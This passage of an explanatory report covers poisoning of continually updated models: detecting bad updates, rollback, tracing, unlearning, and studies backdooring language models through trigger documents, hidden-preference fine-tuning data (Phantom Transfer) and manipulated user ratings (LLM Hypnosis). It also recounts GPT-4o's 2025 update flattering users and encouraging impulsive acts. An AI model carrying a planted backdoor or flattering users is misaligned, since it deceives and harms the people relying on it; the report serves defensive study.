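| Largest clean angle | 80 | 92.3 | 60 | 86.2 |
| 90th percentile | 85 | 93.8 | 70 | 89.2 |
| 75th percentile | 95 | 84.6 | 80 | 80.0 |

BAIT was harder to detect because it alters only half of the classes in a task.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without the share of tasks that were poisoned, which Pawlak and colleagues give as 8%. A detector that never raised an alarm would then score 92%, about the same as theirs on BASE and better than theirs on BAIT. At that share, the first row of the table would also imply that only about half of the alarms for BASE, and a third of those for BAIT, were right.

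However, the detailed results fit a test with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, not an 8% share of poisoned tasks. In such a test, the largest-angle threshold would have raised one false alarm, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have only 69% accuracy. On this reading, 16 of the 17 alarms for BASE and 12 of the 13 for BAIT were correct, so the detector did much better than the 8% figure suggests.

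In deployment, the share of alarms that are correct would depend on how common attacks are. If the detector wrongly flags one in 45 clean updates and attackers poison 8% of updates, about 76% of alarms would be correct for BASE and 70% for BAIT. If attackers poison only 1%, those shares fall to about 27% and 21%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the estimate comes from a single false alarm, and the true rate could be several times higher.

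At a rate of one false alarm in 45 updates, the shop would get one about every four years, and a system that updated every five hours would get one about every nine days. Operators can limit the harm from false alarms by setting the flagged data aside for inspection instead of deleting them.

All the clean tasks in the test came from one dataset, so the false-alarm rate could be higher under real drift. A product line photographed in a new style might change the activations as much as an attack does. The threshold also depends on the first task being clean, since poison there could raise $\alpha$ and hide later attacks.

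### Comparing two updates in a row

A large update can also mean that the model is recovering from an earlier attack. Suppose an attack has left the one-weight estimator at 14 when the true value is 10. Clean readings would pull it back towards 10, but a check based only on update size might reject the data that would repair the model.

Hu and Duan designed a task-to-task check that avoids this problem. It combines the last two updates into one score:

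$$d_t=\big\|\,D_t\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})-D'_t\,(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_{t-2})\,\big\|$$

They choose the matrices $D_t$ and $D'_t$ to cancel the influence of the older weights $\theta_{t-2}$. In the one-weight model, where $y_t$ is the reading in task $t$ and $c_t$ sets the strength of the penalty, the expression inside the bars becomes

$$\frac{w_t-w_{t-1}}{1-c_t}-\frac{c_{t-1}\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})}{1-c_{t-1}}=y_t-y_{t-1}$$

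The score therefore measures only how much the last two readings disagree. If the estimate is 14 and the next two clean readings are both 10, the score is 0, even though the estimate is moving.

A rise from 10 to 30 and a fall from 30 to 10 both score 20, so a high score does not show which of the two tasks is poisoned. Hu and Duan's algorithm therefore discards both updates and restores $\theta_{t-2}$. With ten isolated attacks in 100 tasks, the system could lose ten clean updates along with the ten poisoned ones.

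Under the same formula, if the true value moved from 10 to 30 and stayed there, the system would raise one alarm, lose two updates and then accept the new value, because later readings would agree with each other. It would respond the same way to an attacker who added 20 to every reading from some point on, and so would come to accept the false readings. An attacker who raised the readings by a small amount each time might never cause an alarm.

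Hu and Duan proved a limit on the damage from infrequent attacks. They set the alarm threshold so that the probability of any false alarm across $T$ clean tasks is at most $\epsilon$. In the one-weight model, this threshold is $\sigma\sqrt{2T/\epsilon}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of ordinary noise. For 100 tasks and $\epsilon = 5\%$, the threshold is about $63\sigma$, so a single attack can be large without triggering the alarm.

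Such attacks do limited harm because the penalty used in the proof gives every task about $1/T$ of the influence on the final estimate. If $K$ attacks each stay just below the threshold, the squared error they cause is roughly

$$\Big(\frac{K}{T}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\epsilon}}\Big)^2=\frac{2K^2\sigma^2}{\epsilon\,T}$$

Hu and Duan's bound for linear regression has the same form. It grows with the square of the number of attacks and shrinks as tasks accumulate, so if attacks double, the system needs four times as many tasks for the same bound. The proof assumes that the attacker alters only labels and that the right answer never changes. A shop that weighted its latest month no more than its first would adapt slowly to new products.

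The full method stores an extra $3p^2+2p$ numbers, where $p$ is the number of weights. For a model with a million weights, that is about three trillion numbers, or 12 terabytes at four bytes each. Hu and Duan suggest keeping only the diagonals of the large matrices, which would reduce this to about 20 megabytes.

They used that approximation in their experiments and raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five. The check found all 10 attacks in 100 tasks, both for a linear classifier on CIFAR-100 features and for a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the attacks were not clearly visible in accuracy, but the score rose sharply each time.

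However, the CIFAR-100 attack was crude. It added 10 to each of an image's 768 features, which moves the image 277 units in feature space. An intake filter might well have caught it, and the test does not show how small an attack the check can detect. Hu and Duan also say that they restored the version from just before the flagged task in these experiments, so the accuracy results may not include the effect of discarding two updates.

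### Going back after a late discovery

Some poison will pass every check, and the operator may find out only when someone exploits it. Suppose the shop has made 24 monthly updates of equal cost and then discovers that an attacker planted a backdoor in the 18th.

The quickest remedy is to roll back to version 17. This takes almost no computation and removes the backdoor if the date is right. But it also removes seven months of good learning, so the classifier would no longer recognise products the shop added in that time.

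If the operator has an image that triggers the backdoor, running it through the saved versions of the model will show when the answer changed. But the attack may have begun earlier. In the accumulative attack by Pang and colleagues, many poisoned batches prepared the model before the damage appeared. The last version that answers correctly may therefore already be poisoned, so the operator may have to go back further and lose more of what the model learned from clean data.

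An operator who has kept the data can recover much of that learning by restoring version 17 and repeating the seven updates without the suspect samples. The operator also needs the replay memory as it was at version 17. Retraining from scratch would mean repeating the original training and all 24 updates. The extra work is worthwhile mainly when the attack began before the oldest saved version or nobody can tell when it began.

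Both kinds of retraining can fail if the operator misses some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that when attackers had altered 1% of the training set, removing 80% of the altered samples and retraining did not remove the harm. If the shop found 80% of 447 poisoned images, it would still retrain on the other 89. The shop might do better to leave out everything from the suspect contributor, or all 10,000 labelled images from that month.

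### Tracing the samples responsible

Shan and colleagues developed a way to find the poison by starting from one input that the model misclassified. They begin with the full training set and remove innocent samples in rounds:

1. For each sample, compute the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class the same probability, as if it had learned nothing from that sample. Samples with similar gradients affect the model in similar ways.
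2. Divide the samples into two clusters by these gradients.
3. For each cluster, briefly retrain the model to forget it while keeping what it learned from the rest. If the model is at least as confident in the attacker's wrong answer as before, treat the cluster as innocent and remove it from the search.
4. Divide what is left again, and stop when no further cluster can be removed.

If $f$ is the original model, $f^-$ the model after forgetting the cluster, $x_a$ the misclassified input and $y_a$ the wrong label, the condition for innocence is

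$$\ell\big(f(x_a),y_a\big)\;\ge\;\ell\big(f^-(x_a),y_a\big)$$

In one CIFAR-10 test, the average loss on the wrong label was initially 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for that label. The loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%) after the model forgot a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it forgot a poisoned one. The method judges samples in groups because a single poisoned sample usually has too little effect to measure.

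Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, including clean-label attacks, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples, and at least 98.4% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. At those rates, it would find about 433 of the shop's 447 poisoned images and wrongly flag about seven clean ones. The poisoned samples it missed may contribute little to the attack. In one test, removing them lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned samples.

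Tracing took between 2 and 209 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. Attackers who knew the method could disguise their samples, but this weakened the attack more than it weakened the tracing. One disguise cut an attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the method still found 96.7% of the poison.

To trace a misclassification back to poisoned training samples, the operator needs the misclassified input, the model and the complete training set. To learn who sent the samples, the operator also needs a record of where each one came from. Shan and colleagues traced poison in fixed training sets, so their results do not show how well the method works after many updates. The method also finds only the poison behind the misclassification being traced, so a second, unrelated backdoor could remain.

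In federated learning, the server never receives the training data, so it has to trace participants instead of samples. Jia et al. do this in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, again starting from one misclassified input. They report that the method worked on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it.

### Making the model forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen samples from a trained model with less computation than retraining. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's data.

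*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an older language model. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used in training, but none consistently matched retraining across attacks and models.

Undoing the poison worked best when it had lowered overall accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test, the poison reduced accuracy to 69.6%. Training further on the remaining clean data raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. Retraining only the last few layers instead lowered accuracy further, to 43.3%, and reversing the gradient steps on the poisoned samples left the model no better than guessing.

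Further training usually failed to remove targeted errors, even when overall accuracy looked good. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on linear models. Poison moves the weights further than the same number of clean samples would, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in directions that clean data barely affect. For example, if poison raises the weight on a feature that is always zero in clean images, the gradient for that weight is zero on every clean image, so training on clean images cannot lower it.

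They also designed a test of whether unlearning has worked. The tester adds faint random noise $\xi$ to some training images and keeps a record of it. After unlearning, the tester computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each original image's pixels, and measures how closely it lines up with the noise:

$$I=\frac{g^\top \xi}{s\,\|g\|}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, these values average zero. Most of the methods did well on a standard privacy test for detecting whether a sample was in the training data, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the samples' influence. An operator could add marked images to each month's data and use them to test an unlearning method before relying on it.

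Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), one of the eight methods, has had some success when the operator knows only part of the poison. It finds weights that matter much more for the suspect samples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned samples. Retraining without those samples would leave the other 90% in the data. SSD can damage the model's other abilities, but *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

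*Delta-Influence* (2024) applies influence functions to unlearning poison. These functions estimate how much each training sample contributed to a prediction. Shan and colleagues had earlier tried to trace poison with a standard influence function. It found less than 69% of the poison in a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor attack, and it had not finished after 15 days on a much larger dataset.

Unlearning is still unreliable in more recent tests. *MUBox* (2025) gave several methods the full list of poisoned samples and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved accuracy when forgetting 2,500 mislabelled images but not when forgetting 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that even when all the data were clean, models that had supposedly forgotten some samples recognised slightly altered copies of them more often than retrained models did.

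Attackers can also make unlearning slower. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially designed data and later ask the company to delete it. Some unlearning methods take longer to remove such data, so the attacker can use up computation without reducing the model's accuracy.

### What each repair costs

The table compares the options for dealing with the shop's backdoor, which was planted in update 18 and discovered after update 24. It lists unlearning at 10% of the cost of all 24 updates.

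| Repair | Training required | Records required | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | None | Saved versions, and the date of the attack | Loses all later learning |
| Rollback, then repeating updates | 7 updates | The same, plus the data since version 17 and a list of suspect samples | Unlisted poison returns |
| Retraining from scratch | 24 updates and the original training | All the data and a list of suspect samples | Unlisted poison returns |
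| Unlearning | Up to 2.4 updates | The current model, the suspect samples and usually the clean data | The poison's effect often remains |

Unlearning saves the most work when the operator discovers the poison late. If the shop had found the backdoor after update 19, the unlearning budget would have been 1.9 updates. Restoring version 17 and repeating two updates would have taken about as much work and given a more reliable result. Release checks that catch an attack one or two updates late are therefore still valuable.

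Saved versions usually take little storage. A model with 100 million weights takes about 400 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so all 24 versions would fit in under 10 gigabytes. Old training data can be harder to keep, because many continual-learning systems discard it and privacy rules may require its deletion. If the shop deleted images after six months, the data from update 18 would soon be gone. The shop could still roll back to version 17, but it could no longer repeat update 18 without the poison or trace the samples responsible.

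## What is known about deployed systems that learn from users, including language models?

Few operators have published details of poisoning attacks on their live systems. NIST lists incidents involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service. In each one, the attackers prepared their samples after the system's release, because they expected the operator to keep updating it.

### Tay and Gmail

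Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. It soon posted racist messages, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that it had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then. Nobody could have reviewed that many tweets, which came at a rate of more than one a second.

NIST calls the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay the first real-world poisoning attack and says that Tay was updated in real time. If so, poisoned input could reach the public model without any effective check. But *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (The Hacker News, 2016) reported that users got Tay to post some offensive text by asking it to repeat what they had written. A chatbot can do that without learning anything, so no defence of the training data would have stopped those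 tweets. Tay composed other offensive tweets itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not identify. It deleted tweets and suspended the experiment, so outsiders had no repaired version to help them work out what had gone wrong.

The method used against Gmail's spam filter is clearer. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by Elie Bursztein of Google, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers were supplying false labels, so an intake filter that checked only the emails would have found ordinary spam. Bursztein does not say whether any attempt changed the spam filter's behaviour. NIST gives a different account, in which attackers sent millions of emails at about the time of the Tay incident so that later malicious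 emails would escape detection. The two accounts may describe different episodes.

Bursztein recommends three precautions, as general advice and not as a record of what Gmail changed:

- At intake, limit how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same user.
- Before release, run the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic and compare their outputs.
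- Also before release, require the new classifier to pass a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content.

Giving less weight to each additional report from the same user makes an attack more expensive but does not rule it out. Suppose a user's first report counts in full, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account then have the weight of about 7.5 reports. But a thousand accounts that each send one report still have the weight of 1,000, and Bursztein notes that criminals routinely buy and sell accounts.

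In the malware case, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files among security companies. The samples caused the service to misclassify that family. A filter that deletes exact duplicates would have missed these samples.

### How companies update language models

A language model learns in several stages, and outsiders can influence the data used in each. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of prompts with good answers, which may come from contractors, the public or another model. In preference training, the developer raises the probability of answers that people rate highly and lowers the probability of answers they dislike.

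Companies repeat the later stages of training after releasing a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch in ChatGPT, each involving new training after pretraining.

### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Under that assumption, larger models take more poisoned documents to attack, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents was enough.

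They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

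They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was noticeably degraded when perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the final rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

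Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment that used less compute, with a different backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned samples when they put many in the same batch, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

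They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

### What a fixed number means for filters

The percentage of poisoned documents a filter removes is informative only alongside the number the attacker can plant, if the number that survive decides whether the attack works. In the gibberish test, the attack failed with 100 or fewer poisoned documents.

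| Documents planted | Share the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents would leave 25 of 250 and stop the attack. But an attacker who planted 2,500 would still have 250 in the training data. Those 2,500 documents would be only about 0.0016% of the largest model's training text, so someone who can publish many web pages could plausibly plant enough to make up for those the filter removes.

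False alarms would also be hard to handle at this scale. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A filter that caught 225 of 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 260,000 clean documents. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned, so the developer would probably have to discard every flagged document without reading it.

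This poison would be easy to find, because long strings of random tokens look nothing like normal writing, but Souly and colleagues did not test filters. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an AI agent in one specific situation, would take more poisoned documents.

### Fine-tuning data that looks clean

Filtering is much harder when each example is harmless on its own. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built such an attack on fine-tuning data:

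1. Take general questions and instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples.
2. Ask a "teacher" model to answer them briefly, with a hidden instruction to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom.
3. Remove every answer that refers to the target, using about 100 search patterns and a second model that looks for favourable sentiment.
4. Fine-tune a different "student" model on the remaining answers.

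The remaining data contain answers such as "59°" to a temperature conversion question, yet the student often develops the teacher's preference. Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing in a category and counted how often it named the target. With Ronald Reagan as the target and 20,000 training examples, Qwen3-14B named him 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 74% and Gemma 4 12B 6%. Models trained on clean versions of the data never named him.

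Draganov and colleagues applied eleven defences to the data. None consistently stopped the attack, although the filters stopped more conventional attacks. One defence was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random, but others gave the defender far more information than a real one would have. For instance, they had a language model filter the data after telling it exactly how the attack worked and which target it promoted. They also had a model rewrite every answer, and trained a classifier on known poisoned examples. The classifier picked the correct source out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

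The main experiments favoured the attacker, who supplied all the fine-tuning data. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Success also depended on the type of prompt. With 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for more constrained prompts.

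The attack here differs from the one in the 250-document result, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A rare trigger phrase never appears in clean text, so adding clean text does little to weaken what the model has learned about it. A general preference has no trigger, so clean answers to ordinary questions may weaken it. If this explanation is right, limiting each supplier to a small share of the fine-tuning data should work well against Phantom Transfer but poorly against a trigger, so a developer would also need to cap the number of examples from each supplier.

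Audits of the finished model sometimes found the attack when data filters had failed. The auditors questioned the model directly, had another model interrogate it, or had it complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to". These audits worked less well when Draganov and colleagues hid the preference behind a password. The researchers recommend combining audits with records of where the data came from and checks on the dataset as a whole.

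### Poisoning through ratings

Attackers can also target preference training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, who planted backdoors by poisoning the human preference data used to train a reward model. In most such studies, the attacker could write both the question and the answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot user can usually only write the question and rate the model's reply.

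*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. When the false statement appears, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. In one test, the false statement described a "wag", an animal that does not exist.

The coin matters because the attacker needs the model to produce the false statement often, while leaving room for training to make it more likely. In a simplified case with two possible answers, let $p$ be the probability of the false one. The attacker can reward it in a fraction $p$ of attempts, and each reward pushes the model towards it in proportion to $1-p$. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

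$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is greatest when $p$ is one half and about 25 times smaller at $p=0.01$. The same condition could cause trouble when a company selects conversations for training, because selecting them by the model's uncertainty would favour these prompts.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. They then asked it multiple-choice questions without the coin instruction. The model chose the false statement about wags 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. Adding the question "What is a wag?" to the attacker's prompts raised this to 65%. The model's general ability, measured by a short test covering many subjects, hardly changed.

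In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without poisoning and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones. As with the trigger attacks, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000, Zephyr still answered questions about wags and financial news as before. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of answers repeated the false claims. Insecure code was an exception. With the standard 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the model's programs turned off a check that protects internet connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

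They also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of single ratings. They call its results comparable, but the figures they report are much lower (11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers), so the training method may matter more than they suggest.

These experiments simulated ratings on small open models and did not attack a commercial service. A company might also catch this version of the attack at intake by removing conversations in which the user dictates the possible answers. If each account were limited to ten ratings, the attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 200. The formal bounds that Bose and colleagues computed help little here because they cover a simple reward model, not a whole language model.

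### Does later training remove the poison?

Souly and colleagues trained a model until the language-switching backdoor they had planted worked almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to explain the differences.

They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and DPO in models with up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but the researchers had not planted those backdoors during pretraining.

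Backdoors planted during fine-tuning can also last. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports work by Xu and colleagues in which a backdoor from one poisoned dataset carried over to more than ten other tasks and remained highly active after further fine-tuning on different data.

An attacker can design a backdoor to survive updates. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) introduces P-Trojan, a backdoor of this kind. The attacker acts only before the model's release and does not know what users will later train it to do. P-Trojan remained effective through fine-tuning on several later tasks. Methods that reduce forgetting, such as replaying earlier data, made it last longer. A developer who uses these methods to preserve a model's abilities may therefore also preserve a backdoor that came with the model.

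The timing of the release check also matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists an attack in which someone adjusts a model's weights before publishing it so that a backdoor emerges only after a user fine-tunes the model. A company that tested the downloaded model and found nothing would have to test it again after fine-tuning it.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

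OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of an update that went wrong without any attack. In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o was excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept such behaviour in check.

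The account shows that OpenAI used ordinary users' ratings in training a widely used model. Before release, OpenAI checked the new version with automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

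The user trial was a weak check on this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that helped train the update. A model that had learned to produce answers that users rate highly would do well in both training and the trial, just as the model trained on blurred kettle photos did well in validation.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI then added tests for excessive agreeableness to its release process and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it was changing how it collects and uses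 feedback, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The longer account does not explain how OpenAI screens ratings before training. It does not mention a limit on how many ratings count from one user account or a test for coordinated voting, or give a figure for the weight of user ratings in the update. Companies have a reason to keep such details private, since Bursztein advises operators to reveal as little as possible to people who probe their systems. But without these details, outsiders cannot estimate how many ratings an attack like LLM Hypnosis would need against ChatGPT.

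### What NIST describes

NIST published its taxonomy of attacks and defences in March 2025. It organises the defences by type of attack, but most of them correspond to a step in the update process:

| Step | Defences NIST describes |
|---|---|
| Intake | Access controls, records of the data's origin and integrity, removal of suspicious samples |
| Update | Voting among models, dropping samples with high loss, added noise, differential privacy |
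| Release check | Accuracy and similar measures, reconstruction of triggers, inspection of the model |
| After discovery | Tracing the poison, then pruning, retraining or fine-tuning the model |

NIST's advice on poisoning has little specific to choosing examples to label or to replay memories, so operators of active or continual learners have to adapt advice meant for fixed training sets.

The taxonomy also describes the weaknesses of these defences. Removing suspicious samples works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. Most defences against backdoors come from research on image classifiers with fixed triggers, and some failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. One of these, activation clustering, groups samples by the model's internal features, and it also failed to stop Phantom Transfer.

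NIST also cites a more basic limit, which is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, if every toaster photo from one supplier has a faint stripe, the stripe could be a trigger or a fault in the supplier's camera. Records of the data's origin could help settle the question because they provide evidence that the images do not contain.

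### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will impose legal duties only on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It would probably not cover the shop's product classifier.

Two paragraphs in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 15* are relevant to systems that keep learning. Paragraph 4 requires developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to address any loops that remain. Paragraph 5 requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components.

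Feedback loops can arise without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats them as one cause of natural changes in a system's data. A lending model, for instance, learns about repayment only from people whose loans it approved, so its decisions shape its next training set. Poisoned ratings could fall under both paragraphs, because the attacker uses the model's output as training material.

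It is unclear whether paragraph 5 covers such attacks. It begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, whereas a user who clicks a rating button is using the system as its operator intended. But it later names attacks on training data without repeating the reference to unauthorised third parties, so a developer could not safely assume that dishonest ratings fall outside it.

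The article does not specify where a defence should sit or how much poison it must stop. An intake filter could help prevent poisoning and a release check could help detect it, while rollback fits both the duty to respond and the "backup or fail-safe plans" mentioned in paragraph 4. The article also requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions and to keep its performance consistent throughout its life. Without regular testing, this would be hard to do for a model that changes every month.

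None of these duties applied as of December 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as employment and credit were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them days earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 will apply to those uses from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2, 2028.

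Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. This exemption is hard to interpret for systems that learn continually. Monthly retraining by an unchanged procedure alters the model but arguably not its design, and the amended provision does not specify whether such retraining counts as a significant design change.
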